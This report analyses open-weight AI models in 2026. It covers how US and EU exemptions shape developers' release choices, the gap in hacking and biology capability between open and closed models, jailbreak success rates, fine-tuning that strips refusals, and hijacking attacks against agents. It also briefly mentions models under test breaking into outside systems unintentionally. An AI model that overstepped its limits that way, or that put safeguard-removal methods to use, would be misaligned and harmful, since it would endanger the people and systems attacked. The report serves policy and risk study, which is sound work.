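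Meta returned to open weights on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, six days after officials previewed the US framework that left open models out of pre-release review. Muse Glimmer was much smaller than the leading models and could run on a personal computer with one graphics card, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). The framework covered only state-of-the-art models, so Meta could have released Muse Glimmer as a closed model without a review, which weakens any link the timing suggests.

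The EU exemption is a more plausible influence on Muse Glimmer. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) describes the model's licence as "permissive", whereas Meta released Llama under its own commercial terms. Of the releases in the table, this one looks most like a developer loosening its licence to qualify for the exemption. But the reasons Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave that day were to avoid concentrating control of AI and to stay ahead of China. ABC News reported that his policy requests concerned energy, infrastructure and distillation.

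Two months later, Meta went back to restrictive terms for a much stronger model. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the licence has "limited commercial terms" that let "many developers" use the model for free. Presumably others have to pay or negotiate. Such terms fail the Commission's test, so the model probably can't qualify for the EU exemption.

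Muse Spark Open may not have qualified for the EU's exemption anyway, because its training may have crossed the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations. The model has 816 billion parameters but uses only 42 billion at a time. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), so the model would cross the threshold after about 40 trillion tokens. Meta didn't give the number of tokens in its announcement, but 40 trillion isn't unusual for a large model.

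The US exemption fits Muse Spark Open better, because the exemption was in place by October and may not depend on the licence. But Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta had just launched a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, which it wanted to keep proprietary. A review of state-of-the-art closed models would apply to Muse Wonder before Muse Spark, so if Meta had wanted to avoid the review by publishing weights, publishing Muse Wonder's would have made more sense.

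Despite the exemption, Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training because the weights would be public, and tested the model against its own framework for severe risks. Meta set the framework's thresholds itself, so this testing is weaker than an outside review, but it is more than the US exemption required.

OpenAI made a similar choice in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss and kept its stronger model, GPT-5, closed. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) lists gpt-oss as a lightweight model under Apache 2.0. The EU exemption had just begun to apply, but the White House framework was still a year away, so only Meta made its choice after the US exemption. Protecting revenue explains both decisions more simply than the exemptions do.

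Developers also used permissive licences before there was an exemption. EU negotiators added the lighter duties for open-source general-purpose models only in late 2023, according to inno3's *Open Source and AI*. The Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates had already released its Falcon model under Apache 2.0 in May 2023, and the French company Mistral released Mistral 7B under the same terms that September, according to the same licence list. Chinese laboratories had turned to open weights soon after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, according to Stanford HAI.

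Developers also have a reason to choose a standard licence because of their customers. In *Unlocking the Weights*, the law firm Cooley tells companies that the licence is the first legal issue to check before they use an open-weight model, and a familiar licence is quicker to check. Cooley also reports that open-weight licences are becoming more customised. If many developers were simplifying their terms to gain the EU exemption, licences should be becoming more standard. Cooley's report is an impression, not a count, but Muse Spark Open fits the trend it describes.

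### Few visible responses on Hugging Face

Most people who publish open models don't work for companies like Meta. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) searched Hugging Face for references to the AI Act. They collected more than 4.2 million repository cards (the pages where owners describe their models, datasets or applications), over a million discussions, and the notes attached to 73 million changes. The repositories dated from 2016 to 2 September 2026, a month after the Commission gained its power to fine model providers. Two of the researchers read every match and agreed on 96 percent of their classifications before discussing the rest.

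Only 1,394 cards, about one in 3,000, referred to the Act in a relevant way. Most had a short statement that the model complied or that its users were responsible for complying. Nine had a claim that the Act or part of it didn't apply.

Some developers may be relying on the open-source exemption without mentioning it. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues think this partly explains the silence, but they doubt that all of those developers qualify. Earlier research they cite found that only 37.8 percent of models on Hugging Face declared a machine-readable licence. Some of the others may have a licence in a separate file, but a developer who published weights to get the exemption would have good reason to make the licence easy to find.

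The search found one developer that cited the Act as a reason for changing what it offered, and the change was to withdraw open models. The owner of the repositories for Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, two older image generators, wrote that it had deprecated them partly to tidy up its range and partly to "get ahead of upcoming compliance requirements" under the Act. A developer loses little by dropping old models, so the Act may have been a minor reason. But even reduced duties can outweigh the benefit of supporting a model that earns nothing.

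The researchers searched only for explicit references in English, and companies usually discuss legal strategy in private. Their results are therefore good evidence that few developers mention the Act publicly, but weaker evidence that few take it into account.

### Staying below a threshold

A developer could also avoid the EU's systemic-risk duties by training a model with slightly fewer than 10^25 operations. Economists detect this kind of response by looking for bunching, which means an unusually large number of cases just below a threshold and a gap just above it. For example, if taxes rise sharply at 50 employees, unusually many firms may have 49.

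This method needs many cases and accurate measurements, and neither is available for large AI models. According to inno3, only about a dozen providers have passed 10^25 operations. Developers often keep their training computation secret, so outsiders must estimate it. If those estimates can be wrong by a factor of two, a model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations could appear to have used 1.6 × 10^25. The estimates for a cluster of models just below the threshold would then fall on both sides of it.

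A cluster could also appear for reasons unrelated to the law. Meta said that its new methods let it match the capabilities of its earlier model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the computation, according to Kahn. A company that makes such an improvement to cut costs might fall below the threshold as a result. To show that the rule caused a cluster, researchers would need to find that an unusual number of models fell just below 10^25 only after the EU chose that figure.

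One of the nine owners on Hugging Face who claimed that the Act didn't apply cited a compute threshold, writing that the Act's general-purpose rules target models trained with more than 10^23 operations. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues note that this figure comes from the Commission's non-binding guidelines, not from the Act. The owner's claim doesn't show that anyone made the model smaller to stay below the threshold.

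### Claiming to be open

Open-washing was common before the exemption took effect. *Rethinking open source generative AI* (Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, 2024) assessed more than 45 text or image generators on 14 dimensions of openness, including training data, scientific and technical documentation, licences and methods of access. Many systems that developers called open source were open-weight at best, and many providers withheld information about their training and fine-tuning data.

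The survey shows that developers had reasons besides the exemption to call their models open source, such as a better reputation. It came out a year before the EU's duties for models began, so it can't show whether the exemption has made open-washing worse. Its standard covers much more than the EU's. A developer that publishes weights and instructions but no training data would do badly on several of the survey's 14 dimensions and could still qualify for the exemption.

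Cerqueira Da Costa overlooks this difference when discussing Chinese models. The article reports that 97 percent of Chinese open-source models have permissive licences, 12 percent disclose their basic training data, and 88 percent are accessible in the EU. It gives no sample size or method, so these figures deserve little weight on their own. It treats the low rate of data disclosure as a failure to meet the Act's definition of open source, but the Act requires only a summary of the data and doesn't make that summary a condition of the exemption. If the figures are right, most Chinese developers choose licences that would meet the Commission's test, but many may be failing to publish the summary, which exempt developers must still provide.

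AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) provides better evidence on the summaries. AIAL, a research group in Ireland, searched for them just after enforcement began in August 2026. It found 39 and concluded that another 20 models should have had one. MiniMax was the only Chinese provider whose summary it could find, although DeepSeek, Alibaba and several others had recently released models.

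Cerqueira Da Costa gives a plausible reason why a Chinese developer might ignore the Act. A company with no office or revenue in Europe has nothing there for the EU to seize. Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, has refused to pay about €100 million in fines from European data protection regulators. The argument is weaker for Alibaba because it also sells goods to Europeans through AliExpress.

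Closed developers were slow to publish summaries too. In December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found no adequate summary for OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 or Mistral's newest models. All three companies had published summaries by August 2026, although OpenAI had not covered all its recent models. AIAL gave most of the summaries it assessed a C for transparency and lower grades for usefulness. Developers with customers in Europe therefore responded to approaching enforcement by publishing documents, often vague ones, rather than by changing how they released their models.

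Some open developers do far more than the exemption requires, which suggests that they want more than reduced paperwork. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on a model from a Swiss research project, lists every training dataset, all of them public. The project also published its training code, a summary that follows the Commission's template and a document on its copyright policy. It releases the weights under Apache 2.0, but people must accept an acceptable-use policy before downloading them.

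*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), an audit of licences, warns that a permissive label doesn't guarantee the rights it implies. Yuskeselieva (2026) reports in *Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code* that the audit found 95.8 percent of models with permissive labels lacked the licence text. That could cause legal trouble for people who build on those models, though a developer can add the missing file in minutes. Developers more likely left the text out through carelessness than to claim an exemption.

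According to inno3, the developers of both Llama and Mistral 7B-Instruct present their models as open while restricting their use. This is true of Llama, but Mistral released Mistral 7B under Apache 2.0, which has no such restrictions. Meta has become more careful about how it describes its models. It answers the FAQ question of whether Llama is open source by describing the licence as "bespoke commercial", and in October it announced Muse Spark Open as an open-weight model.

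### The July 2026 letter

Companies that publish weights were lobbying for favourable rules before the US exemption existed. The letter that Nvidia and others published on 24 July 2026 initially had 25 signatories. Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) that the model developers among them, including Meta, Mistral and Black Forest Labs, all published weights already, and that none of the 25 sold access to a closed frontier model. The second claim was doubtful for Meta, which had offered selected partners access to its closed model Muse Spark in April.

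Axios reported that Google and OpenAI, which mostly offer closed models, signed Nvidia's letter over the following weekend. A later copy has more than 250 names, including Amazon and SpaceX but not Anthropic. Signing did not commit a company to release anything, so a signature is a poor guide to what the company will do with its own models.

The signatories asked for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, investment in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and no "premature restrictions" on open models, a phrase from Nvidia's original text. They also asked policymakers not to treat all distillation as theft. They didn't ask to be excused from testing.

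Their immediate worry was probably a ban. *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (Shepard, 2026) reports that the letter came out a week after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which had led officials in Washington to consider a crackdown on Chinese AI. Tom's Hardware noted reports from the same week that the Trump administration was reviving a plan to ban Chinese models. American developers of open models had reason to fear that such restrictions would spread to them.

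Officials previewed the framework 11 days after the letter. It isn't clear whether the letter influenced them, but the order of events makes the exemption's effect harder to measure. If companies that already publish weights help win an exemption, open releases and lighter rules will tend to appear together even if the exemption changes nobody's behaviour.

### Business reasons to publish weights

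Open models help Nvidia sell chips, which gives it a strong reason to publish weights under almost any rules. Businesses that download a model often run it on their own servers or rent capacity from smaller cloud companies. Unlike Google and Amazon, these businesses and cloud companies don't design their own AI chips, so many buy Nvidia's. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said early in 2026 that open models produced a quarter of all AI-generated tokens. An exemption that saved Nvidia some paperwork would add little to what it can earn from chips.

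Being behind competitors gives a company another reason to publish weights, as formal models of a race between developers predict. In June 2026 Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 47.7 on an index of model capability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, compared with 53.9 for Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.6. Meta had also struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to ABC News.

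Chinese competition strengthens this reason for American companies. Zuckerberg said in August that the US had to rethink its policies for American companies to lead in open-weight models. Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Unveils New 'Open' AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026) presented Muse Spark Open as a response to Chinese models, and Meta advertised it as the most capable American open-weight model. That claim would appeal to customers who wanted open-weight models but worried about using Chinese ones, particularly while Washington was discussing a ban.

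Demand for open models was also growing for other reasons. BNN Bloomberg reported that businesses had become wary of rising AI bills and of security incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Hugging Face had used a Chinese open-weight model to defend itself in July because closed models restricted cybersecurity work. Some of these businesses would have wanted open models whatever the law required of developers.

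The companies that keep their best models closed also have a clear commercial reason to do so. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to models that nobody else can offer, and Axios reported in July that both were preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors would value them partly on that revenue. The US exemption would be worth far less to such a company than what it would give up by publishing its best model.

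The exemptions could still have a small effect. A company already close to publishing a model might take the lighter duties into account, especially when choosing the licence. But the business reasons explain which companies publish and which models they choose. The exemptions alone would not explain why Nvidia publishes large models or why Meta kept Muse Wonder closed.

### The months since August 2026

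None of these releases is a documented case of a developer opening a model because of an exemption. Meta's announcement of Muse Spark Open doesn't mention one, and neither do the news reports on Muse Glimmer. Exemptions may still have influenced the releases, because a company gains little by saying that it published a model to avoid a review, and its internal discussions might show motives that its announcements leave out. Researchers could ask developers in a confidential survey how they would have released their latest model if open and closed models had the same duties.

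Four months is long enough for a developer to publish an existing model. Meta released an open version of Muse Spark about six months after launching the original. But four months is too short to see whether developers plan new models around the rules, because the models they released this autumn were probably already in development when officials previewed the framework.

With Muse Spark Open, Meta made a closed line of models partly open after August. The US exemption might have encouraged this, but Meta had already said in April, before President Trump signed the order that led to the framework, that it hoped to open later versions. The exemption could have affected the model's release date or size without being the reason for the release.

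Developers also could not easily rely on the exemption, because the framework was secret and officials had said they might extend it to open models. Even if few developers responded to such an uncertain exemption, they might respond differently to a permanent one in a binding law.

The EU may provide a clearer test before August 2027, when its duties begin to apply to models that were on the market before August 2025. Developers that published these models under restrictive licences will have to write full documentation or, if the models are below the systemic-risk threshold, switch to a permissive licence. If many developers of models below the threshold switch licences in the months before the deadline, and developers of models above it don't, the exemption will be the most likely reason.

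## Tests of whether open models are more dangerous

An exemption leaves some models outside a rule even if it doesn't change any developer's release decisions, so it matters how dangerous those models are. The danger depends on what a model can do, how well its safeguards hold, and how much its release adds to what people could already get.

Suppose 100 criminals want an AI model that can break into company networks, and 60 already have an open model that can do it. A developer then trains a new model with the same ability. If the developer hosts the model with safeguards that stop nine attackers in ten, 4 of the other 40 criminals get help. If it publishes the weights and all 40 can run them, 36 more criminals get help than under hosting. The difference would be only 4 or 5 if 95 of the criminals already had such a model, and zero if the new model couldn't break into networks.

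### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers usually measure the capability gap by how long ago the best closed model could do what the best open model can do now. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index from Artificial Analysis that keeps scores comparable over the years. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap for K3.1 Pro was only 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, because by this measure the gap grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model.

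Averaging over a longer period avoids that problem. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, compared the best open and closed models on every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, using an index that their research group, Epoch AI, builds from many benchmarks. The average gap was four months when they counted an open model as having caught up unless the earlier closed model was significantly better, and six months when they required the open model to score higher. Published figures therefore differ partly because they use different definitions of catching up.

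The choice of tests matters even more. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek's own results put the gap at about two months. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance and included some that developers couldn't see. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, also found a larger gap on private tests, where open models were 8 to 10 months behind, than on public ones, where they were 4 to 6. Edwards and Emberson suspect that open developers tune their models more aggressively to public tests.

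The gap also varies by subject in CAISI's results. GPT-5.5 was one of OpenAI's leading closed models at the time, and GPT-5.4 mini was a smaller, cheaper closed model.

| Test | GPT-5.5 (closed) | GPT-5.4 mini (closed) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (open) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 100% | 90% | 97% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 87% | 90% |
| Public software engineering test | 81% | 73% | 74% |
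| Private software engineering test | 78% | 41% | 44% |
| Difficult hacking challenges | 71% | 32% | 32% |
| Combined score, with 95% interval | 1260 ± 28 | 749 ± 46 | 800 ± 28 |

The gap was small in mathematics and science, partly because the leading models were already close to full marks. In hacking and on the private software test, GPT-5.5 solved roughly twice as much as DeepSeek V4 Pro. GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher on CAISI's combined scale, where every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so its odds were about 14 times as high.

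The gaps in other subjects fall in between. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that they are 4.4 months behind in the length of task they can complete. Mozilla advocates open source, but its figure is close to Epoch AI's.

### The gap in cyber skills

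Cyber skills matter most for the US rules, because the June 2026 order based its review on them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave open and closed models 70 hacking tasks, from ones a technically minded novice could do to ones that need an expert. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the best open model of June 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed Anthropic model released four months earlier.

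AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. On this test, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from nearly seven months earlier. AISI considers this the weaker comparison because it has few such networks. Most open models of 2025 had been 6 to 10 months behind, so the gap had narrowed.

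Kimi K3 got further a month later, in joint tests that UK AISI / CAISI (2026) ran before Moonshot published the weights. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models had completed it six and seven times. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so K3's success suggests more danger to small, poorly protected companies than to well-defended ones.

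K3 was much further behind at developing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. In 41 tasks based on real flaws in the Chrome browser's engine for running web code, it never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target. The leading closed models did so in 20 tasks on average. Yet Raschka puts K3 only 95 days behind on general capability when its weights came out. A general index can therefore make an open model look closer to the frontier than it is in a particular dangerous skill.

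Relying on one cyber test can also be misleading. In August 2026 Z.ai reported that its next model, GLM-5.3, had scored 84.5 percent on a test of finding known security flaws, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It was behind both on exploits, by Z.ai's own figures. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, combined several cyber tests and placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models.

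### When the exempt model is the stronger one

Among the strongest models, the open or closed label predicts capability well. In Artificial Analysis's ranking for 1 September 2026, reproduced by Mozilla, the top four models were closed and the next four were open. Below the top, the label predicts little, because companies also sell access to closed models much weaker than the best open ones.

The open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, matched or beat the closed GPT-5.4 mini on every CAISI test with results for both. V4 Pro is probably more capable, though the intervals around their combined scores overlap slightly.

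Under the EU AI Act, OpenAI has all the ordinary duties for a general-purpose model when it sells access to GPT-5.4 mini in Europe. DeepSeek could be exempt from three of those duties for V4 Pro if it met the exemption's other conditions. Epoch AI classes V4 Pro's licence as unrestricted and estimates that DeepSeek trained it with 9.7 × 10^24 operations, just below the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. If the true figure were just over 3 percent higher, the model would cross that threshold and lose the exemption.

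The US framework of August 2026 covers only state-of-the-art closed models, so it wouldn't apply to GPT-5.4 mini either. Around 1 September, Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model, reached a score on Artificial Analysis's index that made it a natural candidate for review. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model, matched that score two months later but was outside the framework.

### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

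Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and developers of closed models can also screen requests and answers with separate programs. People who download an open model's weights can remove these safeguards, so testing only the published version is a poor measure of what the model could do for a determined attacker.

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's best training methods, which few attackers would have.

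Altering the published model removed almost all of its refusals without reducing its general ability. In one written biology test, the published model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version did better than human experts. The altered version was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that weakness.

The researchers compared the altered model with a non-refusing version of o3, a closed OpenAI model from earlier that year. That version stood in for what an attacker might get from a closed model by evading its safeguards. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and scored lower on the rest. It was also weaker than o3 in cybersecurity. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests and found the two about equal on average.

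OpenAI had set a "High" capability threshold, which in biology means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss didn't reach this threshold in biology or cybersecurity, even after the additional training. OpenAI had an interest in finding its model safe to release, and it set the threshold, ran most of the tests and made the decision. But the test design was demanding, and a developer that wanted an easier test could have reported only how often the published model refused.

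The findings apply to gpt-oss, not to open models in general. OpenAI's researchers judged in 2025 that the best models still struggled to carry out complex cyberattacks from start to finish. Less than a year later, an open model could sometimes complete such an attack in a simulated network.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If people can train refusals away, a developer might instead keep the model from learning dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Deep Ignorance* by filtering out text related to biological threats and then training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They then attacked the models by training them on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed.

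The filtered models resisted this over up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times what earlier methods of protecting a finished model had withstood. They were no worse at unrelated tasks. But they could still use dangerous information that someone gave them in a prompt or let them look up, so filtering protects less when a model can search the web.

OpenAI's study was less encouraging. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of some biology data in gpt-oss's training, but not in that of o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. Once both had stopped refusing, gpt-oss was no worse at biology than its general ability would predict. The two findings are compatible, since a model trained on half as much material about a subject may still learn most of it, whereas *Deep Ignorance* aimed to remove the material altogether. But the models in *Deep Ignorance* were also small, and a larger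 one might infer more of the missing material.

Filtering would probably be harder to apply to cybersecurity. The skills a model needs to find and fix software faults are largely the ones an attacker needs, and programming is one of the main things customers want from these models.

### Safeguards in the models of 2026

Government tests in 2026 examined how well the leading open models' safeguards worked before anyone tampered with them. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests. It was moderately resistant to publicly known tricks for getting around refusals, and its answers often became less detailed when testers used them. But it never refused in ten tasks that asked it to develop a working exploit without an openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than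 the American models in the test.

GLM-5.2 did better against hijacking, in which someone hides instructions in an email or document to make an AI agent act against its user. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked. When CAISI developed new attacks for each model, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than other open models but not as long as the closed American ones. These safeguards protect the model's owner, who has no reason to remove them, so publishing the weights undermines them much less.

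Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in the joint British and American tests. AISI reported that safeguards hardly hindered its own evaluations of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

In September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic tested Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attacks, depending on the test, but didn't work against Anthropic's Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which is a reason for caution, but the finding about GLM-5.3 is plausible because government testers had found similar weaknesses in its predecessor.

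The result for Claude needs more qualification, because safeguards on closed models fail too. In June 2026 researchers reportedly bypassed the safeguards on two Claude models, which led to the US export order. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) says its experts found a "universal jailbreak", a method that works across many harmful requests, for every system they had tested. Finding one for biological misuse took about 10 minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later.

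When someone gets around a hosted model's safeguards, the company can block the method. If the weights are published, anyone who removes the safeguards can share the altered copy with everyone else. Whether a model is open or closed is therefore a good guide to whether its safeguards will still matter a year after release, though a poor one to how often it refuses requests at release.

### What a release adds

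In 2024 there was little agreement on how to judge the third part of the risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a method in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They asked anyone who claims that open models are dangerous to work through six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Establish how large the risk already is without open models.
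3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Give evidence of what open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked earlier studies of misuse, including biological weapons, cyberattacks, disinformation and scams, against these steps and found that most left some out. For instance, researchers might show that a model gave accurate information about a pathogen without checking whether a search engine gave the same information. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the research at the time was insufficient to say how much risk open models added. The models they considered were much weaker than today's.

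An experiment by Epoch AI supplies some of the missing evidence for one threat. Browser makers often publish the code that fixes a security flaw before the update reaches users, and in the meantime an attacker can study the fix to learn about the flaw. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for about $1,000 each.

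Under the 2024 framework, both the threat and the evidence are specific in this case. Skilled people could already write such attacks by hand, so the model makes them faster and cheaper rather than creating a new danger. Browser makers could respond by delivering fixes sooner after publishing them. The largest uncertainty is how many criminals who previously lacked the skill would now pay $1,000 and succeed.

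OpenAI made its own marginal-risk comparison for gpt-oss. Because it couldn't intervene after release, it gave more weight than usual to what the model would add to existing technology. On most biology tests, it found that another open model already scored as well as gpt-oss or nearly as well. After additional training by OpenAI, gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher on SecureBio's tests than a DeepSeek model with web access. OpenAI didn't give rival open models the same training, so it probably overstated what gpt-oss added.

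The cyber tests show how quickly the small additions that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns about can add up. In the simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 in June 2026 and Kimi K3 reached step 17 in July. Neither went beyond what closed models could do, and K3 was only six steps ahead of GLM-5.2, the previous best open model. A third model could gain another six steps and reach step 23, and each developer could still describe its own contribution as modest.

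Comparing an open model only with closed ones can understate the risk it adds. Four closed models had completed the simulated attack before K3 did, so by that comparison K3 added no risk. But an attacker using one of those closed models would have had to get past its safeguards and avoid notice by the company hosting it, and K3's open weights removed both obstacles.

AISI concludes that while only closed models have a dangerous skill, defenders can use those models to find and repair weaknesses before the skill becomes available without safeguards. In July it estimated that they have four to seven months to do this. Epoch AI's cyber index puts the delay before open models catch up slightly longer, but still well under a year. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber skill that AISI had seen, and AISI couldn't say whether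 open models would follow as quickly. Five months later, Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was strong at building complete attacks without human help.

That preparation time would disappear if a developer published the weights of a leading closed model, but it wouldn't change if the published model only matched the best open one. The marginal risk of a release therefore depends much more on how capable the model is compared with other open models than on the fact that it is open.

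### How open models help defenders

Open models also help defenders. AISI points out that users can run them without sending data to an outside company, which matters to a hospital or bank examining its own security flaws.

Open models are also cheaper to run. AISI estimates that one long run on its simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with about $85 with comparable Claude models. The lower cost lets a small security team test its systems more often, but it also allows more attempts by an attacker, who needs to find only one weakness.

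The best-known example of defensive use is Hugging Face's reliance on GLM-5.2 during the July 2026 breach. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, considers this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A hospital, for example, can't change its methods in a week as a ransomware gang can.

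Both are partly right, but open release helps most where defenders can act on what they learn. A browser maker can fix a flaw for hundreds of millions of people with one automatic update. A hospital with old equipment may be unable to install a fix for months, even if an open model finds the flaw for free.

Defenders can also get a strong model without an open release. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations, which found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had a comparable model. In August, Z.ai also released GLM-5.3 first to chosen security partners. This gives a head start only to the defenders the company selects. They are likely to include the company running a popular open-source program, but probably not a regional water company.

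### Openness, compute and direct tests as predictors

Regulators can sort models by whether the weights are public, by how much computation went into training, or by what the models can do in tests. Openness is the easiest to check. Training computation is harder for outsiders to verify, but the developer knows it before the model is finished. Tests come closest to measuring the hazard, but they cost the most.

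Data from Edwards and Emberson allow a rough comparison of the three. A higher score on Epoch AI's index means greater general capability. The computation figures are estimates.

| Model | Weights | Training operations | Capability score and range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | Open | 4.1 × 10^24 | 131 (127–136) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Open | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 (143–152) |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 (145–155) |
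| GPT-4, June 2023 version | Closed | 2.1 × 10^25 | 122 (119–126) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Closed | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142 (140–148) |
| Grok 4 | Closed | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 (144–154) |

Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek V3.2 are both open, and their developers used almost the same amount of computation. But their scores differ by about 16 points, twice the average gap between the best open and closed models in early 2026. DeepSeek V3.2 came out eight months later, and training methods had improved by then. Grok 4 scored about the same as V3.2 with roughly 120 times the computation, though Epoch AI labels that estimate speculative.

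Computation is a better guide to capability when comparing models that one company released at about the same time. Of OpenAI's August 2025 models, GPT-5 used about 13 times as much computation as gpt-oss and scored 150 against 141. Across companies and years, a fixed threshold such as the EU's misses a growing number of capable models as developers learn to build them with less computation. Kimi K2.5 is below that threshold but scores higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is above it. The two models' score ranges overlap, but K2.5's range is well above that of GPT-4, which also exceeds the threshold.

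General capability is only a proxy for danger. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored almost the same in mathematics and science, but GLM-5.2 solved 39 percent of the hacking challenges and V4 Pro solved 32 percent. A regulator worried about cyberattacks would learn more from the hacking test than from any other measure.

Direct tests can still go wrong, usually by making a model look safer than it is. In an extreme case, gpt-oss scored zero in biology before OpenAI altered it. AISI didn't try to get the best performance from the open models it tested, and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. Testers also need access to an open model before its release for their results to affect it, but under the White House framework, only closed developers are asked to provide that access.

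Whether a model is open predicts its capability less well than a test does, but openness affects risk in ways that capability tests don't measure. If two models are equally good at hacking, the one with public weights is more dangerous, because users can remove its safeguards and the developer can't undo the release. This difference is trivial for a model that can do little harm, but it grows with the model's capability. Exempting open models at every level of capability therefore removes the most protection when models are most capable, because that is when openness adds the most danger.

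## Records of misuse and accidents

Government agencies, security firms and AI companies record some attempts to harm people with AI models. In 2026, several developers also had accidents in which models being tested broke into outside computer systems that nobody meant them to attack.

### Misuse of open models

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has linked open models to a recent increase in hacking. In the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), published on 24 November, three officials reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers use "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that security teams originally used to test their own defences and that let an AI model carry out much of an intrusion by itself. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, quotes the officials as saying attackers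 combine these programs with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell illicit access to hosted models.

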